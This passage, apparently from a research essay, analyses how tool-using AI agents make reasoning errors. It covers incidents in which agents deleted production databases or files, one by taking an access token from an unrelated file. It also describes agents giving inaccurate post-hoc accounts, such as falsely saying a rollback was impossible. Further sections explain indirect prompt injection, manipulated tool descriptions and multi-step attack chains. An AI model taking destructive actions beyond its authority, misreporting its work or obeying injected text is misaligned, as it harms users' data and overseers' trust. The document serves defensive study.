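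Alexey Grigorev, who founded DataTalks.Club, an online school for data engineers, wanted a second website to share the school's infrastructure. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude advised against this, but he went ahead to avoid the cost and trouble of two setups. He used Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources and keeps a state file describing what it manages. The state file was missing when the agent started work. The agent later unpacked an archive, and an older state file replaced the current one.

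The agent then proposed cleaning up with `terraform destroy`. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes the reasoning as "if Terraform created the resources, Terraform should remove them." The inference is reasonable, but it relied on a false premise about which resources the file described. The command removed the database, the private network, the servers and the load balancers.

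This is the clearest false premise of the five, and the trace contained evidence against it, since the agent had unpacked the archive itself. An inter-step check with access to the whole trace might have caught the error. Grigorev found the agent's argument logical, let the command run, and believed until it finished that it was deleting only the new resources. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, based on an interview with him, lists a mode that skips permission prompts among the causes. A prompt might not have helped, though, because he believed the same false premise.

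The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When it encountered mismatched credentials, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting provider Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the deletion request. According to Crane, the whole thing took nine seconds.

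At least two kinds of step error are plausible. The agent may have falsely assumed that the deletion would affect only staging, though the only evidence for this is the explanation it wrote when Crane asked for one. It may also have gone against its instructions. It quoted a rule against destructive commands that the user has not requested, which Crane says is consistent with Cursor's documented prompt and his project's own rules. But the quoted rule is about commands in Git, the version-control system, so it covers a call to Railway only if read broadly. There may also have been an invalid inference, since neither Crane nor Railway explains why deleting storage should have fixed a credential mismatch.

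*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit post about a personal website. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands unsupervised. The agent ran the database tool Prisma's `prisma migrate diff` command and gave the live database as the "shadow" database.

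Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains why that destroyed data. To plan a change, older versions of Prisma replay a project's past changes in a disposable shadow database, which they wipe at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt. In this case, Prisma emptied the live database and rebuilt it from an outdated set of changes. Two tables disappeared altogether because that set did not include them.

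According to Antipov's headline, the agent confused production with a test environment. It would also fit the facts if the agent knew it was using the production database but thought Prisma would only read it, which is a natural guess about a command named "diff". Both are false premises, but an agent would correct the first by checking the database address and the second by reading the manual.

A junction is a Windows folder entry that points to another folder. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent repairing software for analysing stock-options data. While rebuilding a test environment, the agent treated junctions as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. There was no remote backup. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* names the agent as Claude Code and reports that it deleted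 48,218 files in 103 seconds.

Both articles are based on one Reddit post, which the user has since deleted. They describe the effects of the agent's deletion but not what the agent wrote beforehand, so the kind of step error is unknown. The agent may have believed that the folders belonged to the test environment, or it may never have considered whether they did.

The reported deletion of a television season by an AI agent should not count as a sixth case of agent failure, because the claim rests on anonymous sources and the broadcaster, TV4, has denied it. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, relayed a claim from the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, whose unnamed sources said that an AI agent had erased a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*. Five days later, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4 had investigated and found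 human error, with no AI involved.

In most of these cases, the known or likely fault is a false belief about the environment, such as that a folder existed, that a file described the right resources, or that a deletion would affect less than it did. A check of intra-step correctness would probably have missed most of these errors. But five cases can't show how common each kind of error is, and all five are dramatic deletions by coding agents whose users chose to post about them. A company whose agent emails a salary file to the wrong person may not notice, and has good reason to keep quiet if it does.

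Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data-security products, including one called Agent Guardian, so its count is more useful for finding further cases than as a measurement. We also can't calculate an incident rate from it without knowing how many runs went without incident.

### Why an agent's apology is weak evidence

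Press coverage of these incidents relies heavily on the agents' apologies. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) concluded from the PocketOS agent's statement that the agent had knowingly broken its guidelines. The statement doesn't support that conclusion, because the agent wrote it after deleting the database, when asked why it had done so. By then its prompt included the loss and the user's complaint, so it could easily infer "I guessed instead of verifying", whether or not it had made anything like a guess before the call. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advised readers to be skeptical of such details for this reason.

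The claims in these statements that can be checked have often been wrong. Gemini's apology said that its commands had sent Gupta's files to "an unknown location", but Gupta's own analysis found that the files had overwritten one another. In another incident in July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a production database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin and told him that a rollback was impossible. As Vanlightly recounts, Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered data that he would have lost permanently if he had believed the agent.

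Asking the model why it acted may still be useful. In a Hacker News discussion of the Gemini incident, reproduced on the site frontpage, one user argued that the model can read the whole context, including parts that some tools hide from the user, and can search it faster than a person can. Another replied that if you give a model an invented history and ask why it did those things, it will explain them just as readily. Both points seem right. An investigator can use the model's apology to decide where to look in the log, but the apology is a new interpretation of the log, not a memory of making the choice. If the software has dropped the earlier reasoning from the prompt, the model has to explain its actions without it.

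The command that ran and the state it left behind are much better evidence. In the PocketOS case, Crane and Railway disagree about a good deal, but they published the same request. The reasoning that the agent wrote before the call is the next best evidence, subject to the doubts about faithfulness already described. In the Supabase case, the agent said during the run that it had to stop and assess the damage. That was a valuable warning, but it does not show what the agent had believed when it typed the address.

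### Experiments without an attacker

Incident reports can't show how often agents take dangerous steps, because people rarely report the runs that went well. Experiments can at least hold the situation fixed. ToolEmu, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues published in 2024, made such tests easier to run by having a language model simulate the tools, so an agent could "delete" files or "transfer" money without affecting anything real. It has 144 test cases covering 36 toolkits, and the safest agent in the original study failed in 23.9% of cases. That figure is now out of date, since the models are several generations old.

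Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, used ToolEmu to test whether agents take risky actions because they don't know the actions are risky. They ran several agents on ToolEmu's 144 cases and collected 934 traces, of which a model-based evaluator identified 524 as containing a risky action. After removing near-duplicates and filtering by hand, they turned each of the remaining 328 traces into three tests.

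| Test | What the model receives | What counts as a pass | Pass rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | A short, abstract description of the situation and the action | It answers that the action is risky | Above 98% for every model |
| Identification | The actual trace, including the risky action | It answers that the trace is risky | 60.3% to 88.4% |
| Execution | The trace up to the point before the risky action | Its next actions get the top safety score, 3 on a scale of 0 to 3 | 4.8% to 25.6% |

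The nine models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On average they passed 78.2% of the identification tests and 13.3% of the execution tests. The gap between identifying a risk and avoiding it was almost unrelated to a model's score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots (rank correlation −0.06). Nine models are too few to rule out a trend, and all of them are much weaker than the best agents of late 2026.

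The execution rates are not estimates of how often agents behave safely, because each of the 328 cases was included after some agent had done something risky in it, and even a minor or unlikely risk is enough to miss the top score. As a rough comparison, the unsafe actions Rahman and colleagues found in newer models doing ordinary work come to about one per 39 runs.

The near-perfect knowledge scores also need careful interpretation. Because all the cases were risky, a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100%. The abstract descriptions also point out the missing check. In one of them, the user has a nearly full disk and "the agent deleted the files without verifying their importance". A model reading this only has to agree that it sounds unwise, while an agent in the middle of the task has to notice on its own that it hasn't verified anything. Part of the gap between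 knowledge and identification may therefore exist because missing checks are hard to notice, rather than because models fail to apply what they know.

The drop from identification to execution is harder to explain away, but a further result suggests that much of it does not come from a lack of ability. When Tang and colleagues added safety guidelines to the prompt, the execution pass rate rose from 15.6% to 69.2% for DeepSeek-R1, from 18.3% to 55.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 9.1% to 53.6% for GPT-4o. Weaker models gained less. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, rose from 4.9% to 16.5%. Like the instruction telling the poker player to apply its rule mechanically, the guidelines added no facts about the case. Having the same model review each proposed action separately raised the pass rates further, to between 45.4% and 79.6%.

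These results fit the incidents fairly well. If asked in the abstract whether to delete a volume without checking what uses it, an agent would almost certainly say no. But the PocketOS agent apparently had such rules in its prompt, and its user still lost the database. Even when guidelines raise the pass rate to 69%, nearly a third of these hazardous cases carry some risk.

### Are these failures of permissions rather than reasoning?

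Many engineers think the agent's reasoning is the wrong thing to study here. "These catastrophic failures aren't really agent failures. They're tool failures," writes Madden, who leads the team behind Prisma. He is promoting a new version that has no shadow database, but his argument is still good. People were wiping databases by running the wrong command against the wrong address long before agents existed. Every agent will make some errors. A safeguard in the platform works against all of these errors, including those nobody has foreseen, and doesn't require anyone to interpret the agent's reasoning, which may be unfaithful or missing.

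The PocketOS incident illustrates this. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted a volume from the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested through the API took effect at once. Railway has since applied the delay to API deletions too. If it had done so a week earlier, the same bad reasoning and the same request would probably have caused only a short outage at PocketOS.

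In a hypothetical example, agents on a platform make a million clean-up calls a year and mistake production for staging in one call out of 10,000, which deletes 100 production databases. If they made this mistake a tenth as often, they would still delete ten. A reliable undo would bring permanent losses close to zero at either error rate.

The argument doesn't show that reasoning is irrelevant. The PocketOS token sat in a file with far too much power, but the data was lost only when an agent formed a bad plan and acted on it. Removing either the excessive permission or the step error would have saved the database, so neither is the sole cause. Roughly, the step error determines whether a loss happens, and the permissions and backups determine how large it is.

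That division is a little too simple. A narrow enough permission can prevent a loss altogether, as when a token for staging can't delete anything in production. An agent's reasoning can also change what permissions it has. The PocketOS agent decided on a deletion before it had the token it used, and then went looking for a way to carry it out.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how far Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane says they could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root". Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, including some tied to one project and environment, but concedes that Railway's process made it easy to create a token with full access. He describes only one of the types he lists, the token for third-party apps, as having granular permissions. PocketOS had created its token to manage web domains. If those domains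 belonged to production, a token limited to the production environment but not to particular operations might still have allowed the deletion. Crane told a critic that "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer."

The other standard safeguard is asking a person to approve risky calls, and it also has weaknesses. Claude Code lets users choose when it must ask, but Fortune (2026) notes that some programmers prefer to let the agent decide more for itself, partly to save time. Users who keep the prompts on can still miss the danger. Docker describes a user who lost all his files with the permission system active, because the system did not detect that the command would expand into something destructive. In a separate case, Claude Code created a folder named `~` by mistake and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. The shell expands an unquoted `~` to the user's home directory,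 so the command deleted that directory instead. A person who approved the command while thinking of the stray folder would have made the same error as the agent.

The objection is weakest when the task itself requires the dangerous permission. An agent that deletes old snapshots from the test account must be able to delete snapshots there. The agent that decided 12 June was earlier than 31 May stayed within the narrowest permission it needed for its job. An undo period would save that snapshot only if somebody noticed the mistake in time.

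Disclosure is worse because backups and undo periods can't reverse it. A company can stop an agent from emailing anyone outside the firm, and probably should for salary data. But if the agent's job includes sending documents to an outside accountant, its permissions have to allow that. The agent then has to pick the right contact, or the file could go to a stranger with the same surname as the accountant.

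For deletions, Madden's side has the stronger practical argument. Delayed deletion, narrowly scoped tokens and separate backups take little effort, and they work regardless of the agent's reasoning. They don't address errors that an agent makes within its proper authority, so a person or a program has to check the premise before those calls run.

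## False premises supplied by an attacker

The losses described so far were accidental, but an attacker can cause the same kinds of loss on purpose by planting text where an agent will read it, such as in a web page, file, email or tool output. This is called indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text to the model. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything.

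The attacker's text reaches the agent as an observation and then stays in the prompt. It can cause an error in the next reasoning step (here, a single inference) in two ways.

### Believing a false fact and obeying the wrong person

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old snapshots from the test account, and the agent looks up the account number in the company wiki, where an attacker has swapped the numbers of the test and production accounts. The agent then deletes snapshots from the production account. It acted on false information from the attacker while following only the user's instructions.

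Now suppose the account numbers are right, but the attacker has added an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. The agent treats this as part of the job and sends the list. This is an authority error, because the agent wrongly inferred that words on a wiki page carry the user's authority. It can make this error without believing anything false about the accounts or the customers.

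An agent can check a fact against a second source, for instance by asking the hosting provider whose credentials it holds. An order is neither true nor false, so the agent has to check who wrote it and whether that person may direct the agent. In their survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that an agent must first decide "what counts as instruction and what counts as data".

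The two mistakes can overlap. If a page falsely states that company policy requires a copy of the customer list, an agent that accepts the claim has a false belief about what it has been told to do. Something similar seems to happen in practice. *INFUSE* (2026), a 40-task benchmark, suggests that GPT-5 often mistakes injected instructions for legitimate prerequisites of the user's task and carries them out while doing the task. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who looked only at the result would usually have no reason to suspect an attack.

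### Valid reasoning from the attacker's premises

In the wiki example, the agent might reason that account 4471 is the test account, that snapshot P is in 4471 and is older than the cut-off, and that P is therefore due for deletion. Like the earlier step about the production credentials, this one passes both the intra-step and the inter-step test, but here the trace contains a statement about who uses the account, written by the attacker. A groundedness check that only compared the claim with its source would also pass the step, because the agent copied the wiki correctly.

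In the authority error, the agent reasons, "The page says to send the list, so I should send it." This inference is invalid as stated, and a strict checker should reject it. It becomes valid if the agent adds the premise that the page's instructions are part of its task, and a lenient checker might supply that premise itself. An attack can therefore succeed without any invalid inference, and a model that reasons more reliably from its premises could follow the attacker's instructions more reliably.

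To protect an agent, a definition of correctness must also cover provenance (where each premise came from and who could have changed it) and authority (who may give the agent orders and on what matters). A step would then pass only if its conclusion follows from its premises, nothing in the trace conflicts with it, each premise comes from a source trustworthy enough for the decision, and each order comes from somebody entitled to give it. A wiki that every employee can edit is trustworthy enough for looking up the office's opening hours, but not for choosing which account to delete backups from.

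Both additions are hard to apply. Users often want an agent to follow instructions in a file, such as a setup guide, so a rule against obeying any file would prevent much useful work. Asking an agent to follow a setup guide presumably authorizes it to install the program but not to email the customer list. In less obvious cases, someone still has to decide what the request authorizes.

An agent can also lose track of where a claim came from when it rewrites what it has read. If it notes that 4471 is the test account and later relies on the note, it may have no sign that the claim came from the wiki. This may matter a good deal, because Chen and colleagues found that a model adopted false claims far more readily from its own thoughts than from outside. But they used problems the model could solve itself, so the gap may differ for facts it can only look up.

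### When the software assigns the wrong authority

The authority error sometimes starts in the software around the model. *LivePI* (2026) tested injection through several channels. Email attacks succeeded 2.0% to 20.0% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks through Gist, a service for sharing text snippets, failed against four models and succeeded 20.0% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Group chat attacks succeeded against every model.

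The researchers then found that the software labelled tool output as a tool result but gave messages from members of the group chat the role "user". Messages from anyone in the chat therefore carried the same authority as messages from the person the model worked for. This probably explains much of the difference, though chat messages may differ from emails in other ways. Repeating the same attacks with only the label changed would be a better test.

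If the label is the cause, asking the model to reason more carefully about authority may not help much, because the harness has given it false information about who is speaking. The harness's developers have to fix the label.

### Manipulated tool choice

An attacker can also influence an agent before it calls any tool. The model chooses a tool by reading the names, descriptions and advertised capabilities of those available, and outsiders write this text for third-party tools. Jing and colleagues review attacks that use such text to steer an agent towards the wrong tool, or towards using the right one incorrectly. They regard the risk as especially relevant to systems built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

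An attacker can supply a false premise without giving the agent any instructions. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which changes to a tool's name, description and parameter format biased agents towards a malicious tool without any prompt injection. The agent's reasoning can again be valid. For example, if a user wants an invoice converted and a malicious tool is described as the best one for converting invoices, the agent may choose that tool and send the invoice to the attacker.

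A check that looks only at observations would miss this, because the false premise was in the list of tools from the start. Jing and colleagues conclude that safe tool use depends less on the model inferring the right behaviour from natural language and more on interfaces that specify what a tool can do and how far to trust it. Their conclusion resembles Madden's argument about databases and seems right, provided that someone other than the tool's author assigns the level of trust. But a survey of attacks can't show how often manipulated descriptions mislead agents in ordinary use.

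### Harmless calls that add up to harm

Provenance is less useful when the attacker is the user. Li and colleagues studied this case with Sequential Tool Attack Chaining (STAC), in which a series of ordinary-looking requests leads to a harmful result. In one of their examples, an agent compresses an important document and deletes the original because the archive contains a copy. It later deletes all archives, including the one with the only remaining copy, because such files are usually disposable.

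The researchers used GPT-4.1 to generate the attacks. It planned chains of two to six tool calls in which only the last call revealed the harm, then ran the calls in a simulated environment to check that they worked. This produced 483 cases, with 1,352 exchanges in total, in areas such as banking, travel and office work. For each case, the researchers gave the agent a history in which the earlier calls had already taken place. An attacking model then had up to three messages to get the agent to make the last call.

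On average across eight models, the attack had succeeded in 80.0% of cases after one message and 91.2% after three. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 87.4% and 93.4%. Magistral-Small, which was sometimes unable to complete the harmful task, had the lowest rate after three messages, at 77.8%. Agents explicitly refused in fewer than 4% of cases. These models are old by late-2026 standards, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

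The rates also don't measure how often an agent would go through a whole chain by itself, because the agents under test had not chosen the earlier calls. The chain was often unnecessary. In a comparison on 390 cases, a single request for the final goal succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full method. Some of that difference may come from persistence, since the full method allowed up to three messages and the single request only one.

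Still, the archive example shows why judging each step separately can fail. A checker that saw only the last request might well approve it, because old archives are often disposable. An inter-step check with access to the whole trace could detect that this archive holds the last copy. But some harmful sequences contain no contradiction for such a check to find. For instance, an agent might send the same person two documents that are harmless separately but together reveal somebody's salary. To catch that, a checker has to determine the combined effect of the calls and whether anyone authorized it.

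Similarly, permission to make each tool call does not imply permission to produce their combined result. A company may allow an employee to compress files, remove duplicates and clear out old archives without allowing them to destroy a patent application.

Li and colleagues tried several defensive prompts with GPT-4.1. The best one told the agent to weigh harms and benefits over the whole conversation before every call. It cut the attack success rate after one message from 87.4% to 58.6%, but after three messages the rate rose to 86.7%. Spotlighting, a technique designed to help models tell trusted instructions from less trusted text, reduced the one-message rate only to 85.3%. That is not very surprising, since the requests came from the person the agent was supposed to serve.

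### How often injection succeeds now

Indirect injection succeeds much less often than STAC, at least against recent models in their developers' own tests. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attacks on browser agents across 129 scenarios. The card also includes results from a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan.

OpenAI's figures come from its own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the August 2026 figures. OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* in October 2026, and Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, so about 2.9% succeeded.

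| Model | Test | Success rate of indirect attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, August 2026 | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.87% |

These figures aren't a fair basis for ranking Anthropic's models against OpenAI's, because the attacks were different and the Gray Swan figures allow an attacker 15 attempts, while OpenAI's are averages over attack attempts. Results depend heavily on how difficult the attacks are. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that the company's latest models had already saturated commonly used robustness tests, so OpenAI trained a model to find stronger attacks.

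In OpenAI's tests, direct attacks succeeded far less often than indirect ones, at about 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.01% for GPT-6 Sol. The models may be better at putting the developer's instructions above a user's than at recognizing that text from a tool has no authority, although the indirect attacks may have been harder to resist.

Independent tests give a wider range. In *INFUSE*, a model judge found that 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised on average, while a simpler automatic check found 15.4%. Those averages include models as old as Claude 3 Haiku, so they probably overstate the risk for the newest ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models and depended more on a model's family and training than on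 its capability. The attackers could see the full conversation, which made their job easier, but an attack counted only if the agent also concealed what it had done.

A single attack success rate can obscure large differences between settings. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If attempts were independent, the rate without safeguards would have reached 90% after about a dozen. Attacks therefore seem to fail in some scenarios after almost any number of attempts but succeed quickly in others, and a real attacker can look for scenarios where they succeed.

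As TechRepublic points out, OpenAI's percentages don't measure the probability of a breach in real use. That also depends on how often agents encounter hostile text and what they have permission to do. The tests focus on malicious instructions, so the results mostly concern the authority error. An agent that ignored every injected order could still delete the production backups because somebody had changed an account number on a wiki page.

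## Measuring the correctness of steps in tool-using agents

Measuring how often an agent's steps are wrong requires someone to label them, and researchers first did this in mathematics. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues published PRM800K, which contains human judgements of about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to maths problems. ProcessBench, by Zheng and colleagues (2025), has 3,400 cases, and the task is only to find the earliest wrong step, which experts had marked. A model can retry a false line of algebra without having changed anything outside its own text, but Fan and colleagues point out that an agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file by the time anyone spots the mistake.

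Researchers use step labels to train and test process reward models, which score individual steps. Developers use these scores to train agents, choose the best of several attempts, and abandon bad search paths early. Because a model that misjudges steps will lead an agent to take wrong actions, most of the benchmarks below test these models rather than agents.

### Labels for 8,509 steps

For AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues took 50 tasks from each of four sets: Wikipedia questions (HotpotQA), web research (GAIA), function calling (BFCL) and customer service (τ²-Bench). Five models, from Qwen3-4B-Instruct to GPT-5, attempted every task, producing 1,000 traces with 8,509 steps in total. Each step is a whole turn and is labeled +1 (correct), 0 (neutral) or −1 (wrong).

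Two people labelled each trace independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps (Cohen's κ was 0.767). They settled the remaining steps by discussion.

The annotators could also see labels from DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which might have swayed them. The final labels matched those of the three models only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time, so the annotators did not simply copy them. When a separate group relabelled 100 traces without seeing the models' labels, they matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps, about five points below the original annotators' agreement with each other. Fan and colleagues conclude that the bias is small. Some of the five-point difference may still reflect bias, since two people who have read the same suggestions tend to agree more.

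The rule for labelling steps after a mistake has a large effect on the numbers. Once an agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. For example, a valid inference from a wrong date gets −1.

### Step accuracy and first-error accuracy

Fan and colleagues report two measures for each scorer. Step accuracy is the share of steps, pooled across all traces, on which the scorer's label matches the human label, so longer traces count for more. First-error accuracy is the share of traces in which the scorer's first −1 falls on the same step as the first human −1. A trace with no −1 from either also counts as a match.

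In this invented trace, the agent is again deleting snapshots more than 30 days old on 30 June.

| Turn | What the agent does | People | Scorer A | Scorer B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Lists the snapshots | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | Opens a wiki page that no longer exists | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | Gives the cut-off as 5 June instead of 31 May | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | Picks out a snapshot from 1 June as too old | −1 | −1 | +1 |
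| 5 | Deletes that snapshot | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 6 | Answers a separate question about storage costs | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Both scorers match the human labels on four of the six turns, for a step accuracy of 67%. B's first-error accuracy on this trace is 100%, and A's is zero. But A flags the deletion, while B marks it as correct. Someone would therefore prefer B for debugging the agent and A for blocking the deletion.

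The table shows some of the results for the 20 models tested.

| Scorer | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |

Based on the label counts that Fan and colleagues published, a scorer that called every step correct would reach a step accuracy of about 63%. Eight of the 11 open models scored lower. The best score, 81.6%, is well above this baseline, but it would be more impressive if half the steps were wrong, since the baseline would then be 50%.

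Accuracy is more misleading when errors are rarer. *SeekJudge* (2026) introduces CUAStepBench, a set of human-labelled steps from agents operating desktop applications. Only about 500 of its roughly 5,000 steps are errors, so a scorer that marked every step as correct would be about 90% accurate. The paper therefore reports F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged steps that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong steps that are flagged).

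As scorers, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B both marked steps as correct (+1) too often, Qwen more so than Gemini. They had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they tended to mark as correct. Whether a search was worth making often becomes clear only later in the run. On the longest quarter of traces, step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points and first-error accuracy by 11 to 22.

Step labels can also mislead when people use them to compare agents. Qwen3-4B-Instruct completed the fewest tasks of the five agents, but a relatively high share of its steps were correct because it tended to give up on hard tasks before making many wrong steps. Stopping early is sometimes careful, but it leaves the task unfinished, which the share of correct steps doesn't capture.

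### One lasting mistake or many wrong steps

In failed GAIA runs, 62.6% of the steps are labeled −1. Fan and colleagues infer from figures like this that runs fail from accumulated mistakes rather than a single one. The labels can't support that inference, because under their labeling rule, one early mistake that the agent never repairs would produce the same figure.

They did test whether the rule is useful. Scorers labelled eight attempts at each GAIA question, with or without the rule, and a selection method used the labels to pick one. Dropping the rule lowered the accuracy of the chosen answers from 64.2% to 50.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking as scorer and from 58.5% to 52.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. With the weaker DeepSeek-V3.2, dropping it raised accuracy from 49.1% to 52.8%. Fan and colleagues suggest that the rule helps only if the scorer can follow how one error leads to another. That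 is plausible, but the percentages all fit a test of 53 questions, in which case the changes amount to only seven, three and two questions.

Duan and colleagues, whose study of recovery appeared earlier, label events instead of steps. An event starts when the agent goes wrong and ends when it recovers, if it ever does, so repeated failed attempts belong to the same event. Turns 3 to 5 of the invented trace would be three wrong steps in AgentProcessBench but one event in Duan and colleagues' dataset. Error rates from the two datasets therefore aren't directly comparable.

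Even the location of an error can be hard to determine. *SearchAuditor* (2026) has annotators mark a critical step in a failed search, along with a span of neighbouring steps that also count as correct answers for where the error occurred. For misleading search results, it sensibly assigns the error to the agent's query if the query was bad, and otherwise to the first step that misread or misused the results.

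*Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) uses a cheaper method that needs no annotators. It labels a step as wrong unless its tool calls match a reference list in number, order, tool and arguments. This gives consistent labels and catches missing calls, which leave nothing in the trace to inspect. But it would also label a step as wrong if the agent reached the goal by a valid route that the benchmark's rules don't cover.

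Careful human labels can also be mistaken. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes an annotation in which an agent is marked as wastefully repeating the same search. The trace shows that the agent had switched to a more general query, which was reasonable. A scorer that read this trace correctly would be marked wrong for disagreeing with the annotation.

### Choosing between two actions

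*ToolPRMBench* avoids some of this ambiguity by having a scorer choose between a correct next action and a plausible wrong one, so random guessing gets 50%. The benchmark has 984 pairs according to its main text, but the counts in its appendix add up to 987.

The wrong actions come from offline and online sampling. In offline sampling, a model receives a correct history and proposes the next action. If the proposal differs in substance from the reference, it becomes the wrong action in a pair. This isolates an error at one step. In online sampling, the model does the whole task by itself, and its earlier errors can affect later steps. When a run fails, another model finds the first wrong step and writes a corrected action.

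A wrong action can look ordinary. In one pair, a user asks an agent to find files with "test" in their names and then copy some of them into a folder called `backup_tests`. The wrong action calls `cp` with the files' paths, which would work on most computers. But this `cp` tool accepts only files and folders in the current directory, so the agent must first change directory with `cd`. The agent understood the request but missed this precondition.

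The table gives the share of pairs that each selected scorer got right. The last three scorers are versions of Qwen3-4B that the benchmark's developers trained on pairs from BFCL and ToolSandbox.

| Scorer | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% |
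| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% | 80.1% | 35.2% | 62.1% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 63.5% | 66.2% | 30.1% | 37.8% | 49.4% |
| Math-Shepherd | 59.3% | 33.6% | 53.0% | 57.7% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7% | 69.4% | 36.9% | 67.0% | 50.8% |
| ToolPRM-Base | 38.1% | 65.1% | 47.7% | 77.7% | 57.1% |
| ToolPRM-CoT | 55.1% | 56.9% | 57.7% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% |

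The two mathematical scorers average about 51%, so their mathematical training is of almost no use here. ToolPRM-GRPO has the best average of all, while ToolPRM-CoT is level with the untrained Qwen3-14B and ToolPRM-Base is below it. These results differ from the paper's text, which places commercial models at the top and says that scorers trained on tool use clearly beat open models.

The training method greatly affected how well the ToolPRM models did on GTA and ToolTalk, whose pairs were not in the training data. Qwen3-4B averaged about 65% correct across the two sets before this training. After supervised training it got 52% (ToolPRM-Base), or 56% if it also learned to write out its reasons (ToolPRM-CoT). After reinforcement learning it got 79%. On GTA, ToolPRM-Base did worse than chance at picking the right action, so a developer would be better off not using it with a new set of tools.

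Oddly, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 do no better than guessing on BFCL's 111 test pairs, although both were among the three models that vetted the benchmark. Qwen3-4B's 30.1% is well below chance, so it systematically prefers the wrong action. This would make sense if many of the pairs resemble the `cp` example, where the direct copy looks like the natural choice to anyone who hasn't read the tool's description closely. But a model also wrote the "correct" actions for pairs from free runs, and ToolPRM-GRPO may have partly learned to recognize them. Its large gain on GTA, where the correct actions came from reference solutions, suggests that this doesn't fully explain its results.

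When scorers chose among eight candidates during tasks from GTA and BFCL, those with higher scores on this benchmark improved the agent's results more, and those below 50% often made the results worse. However, picking the better of two actions, as the benchmark requires, is easier than judging one action on its own. An agent about to delete a folder usually has only one call ready, and even if it has two, both may be bad.

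### Planning without execution

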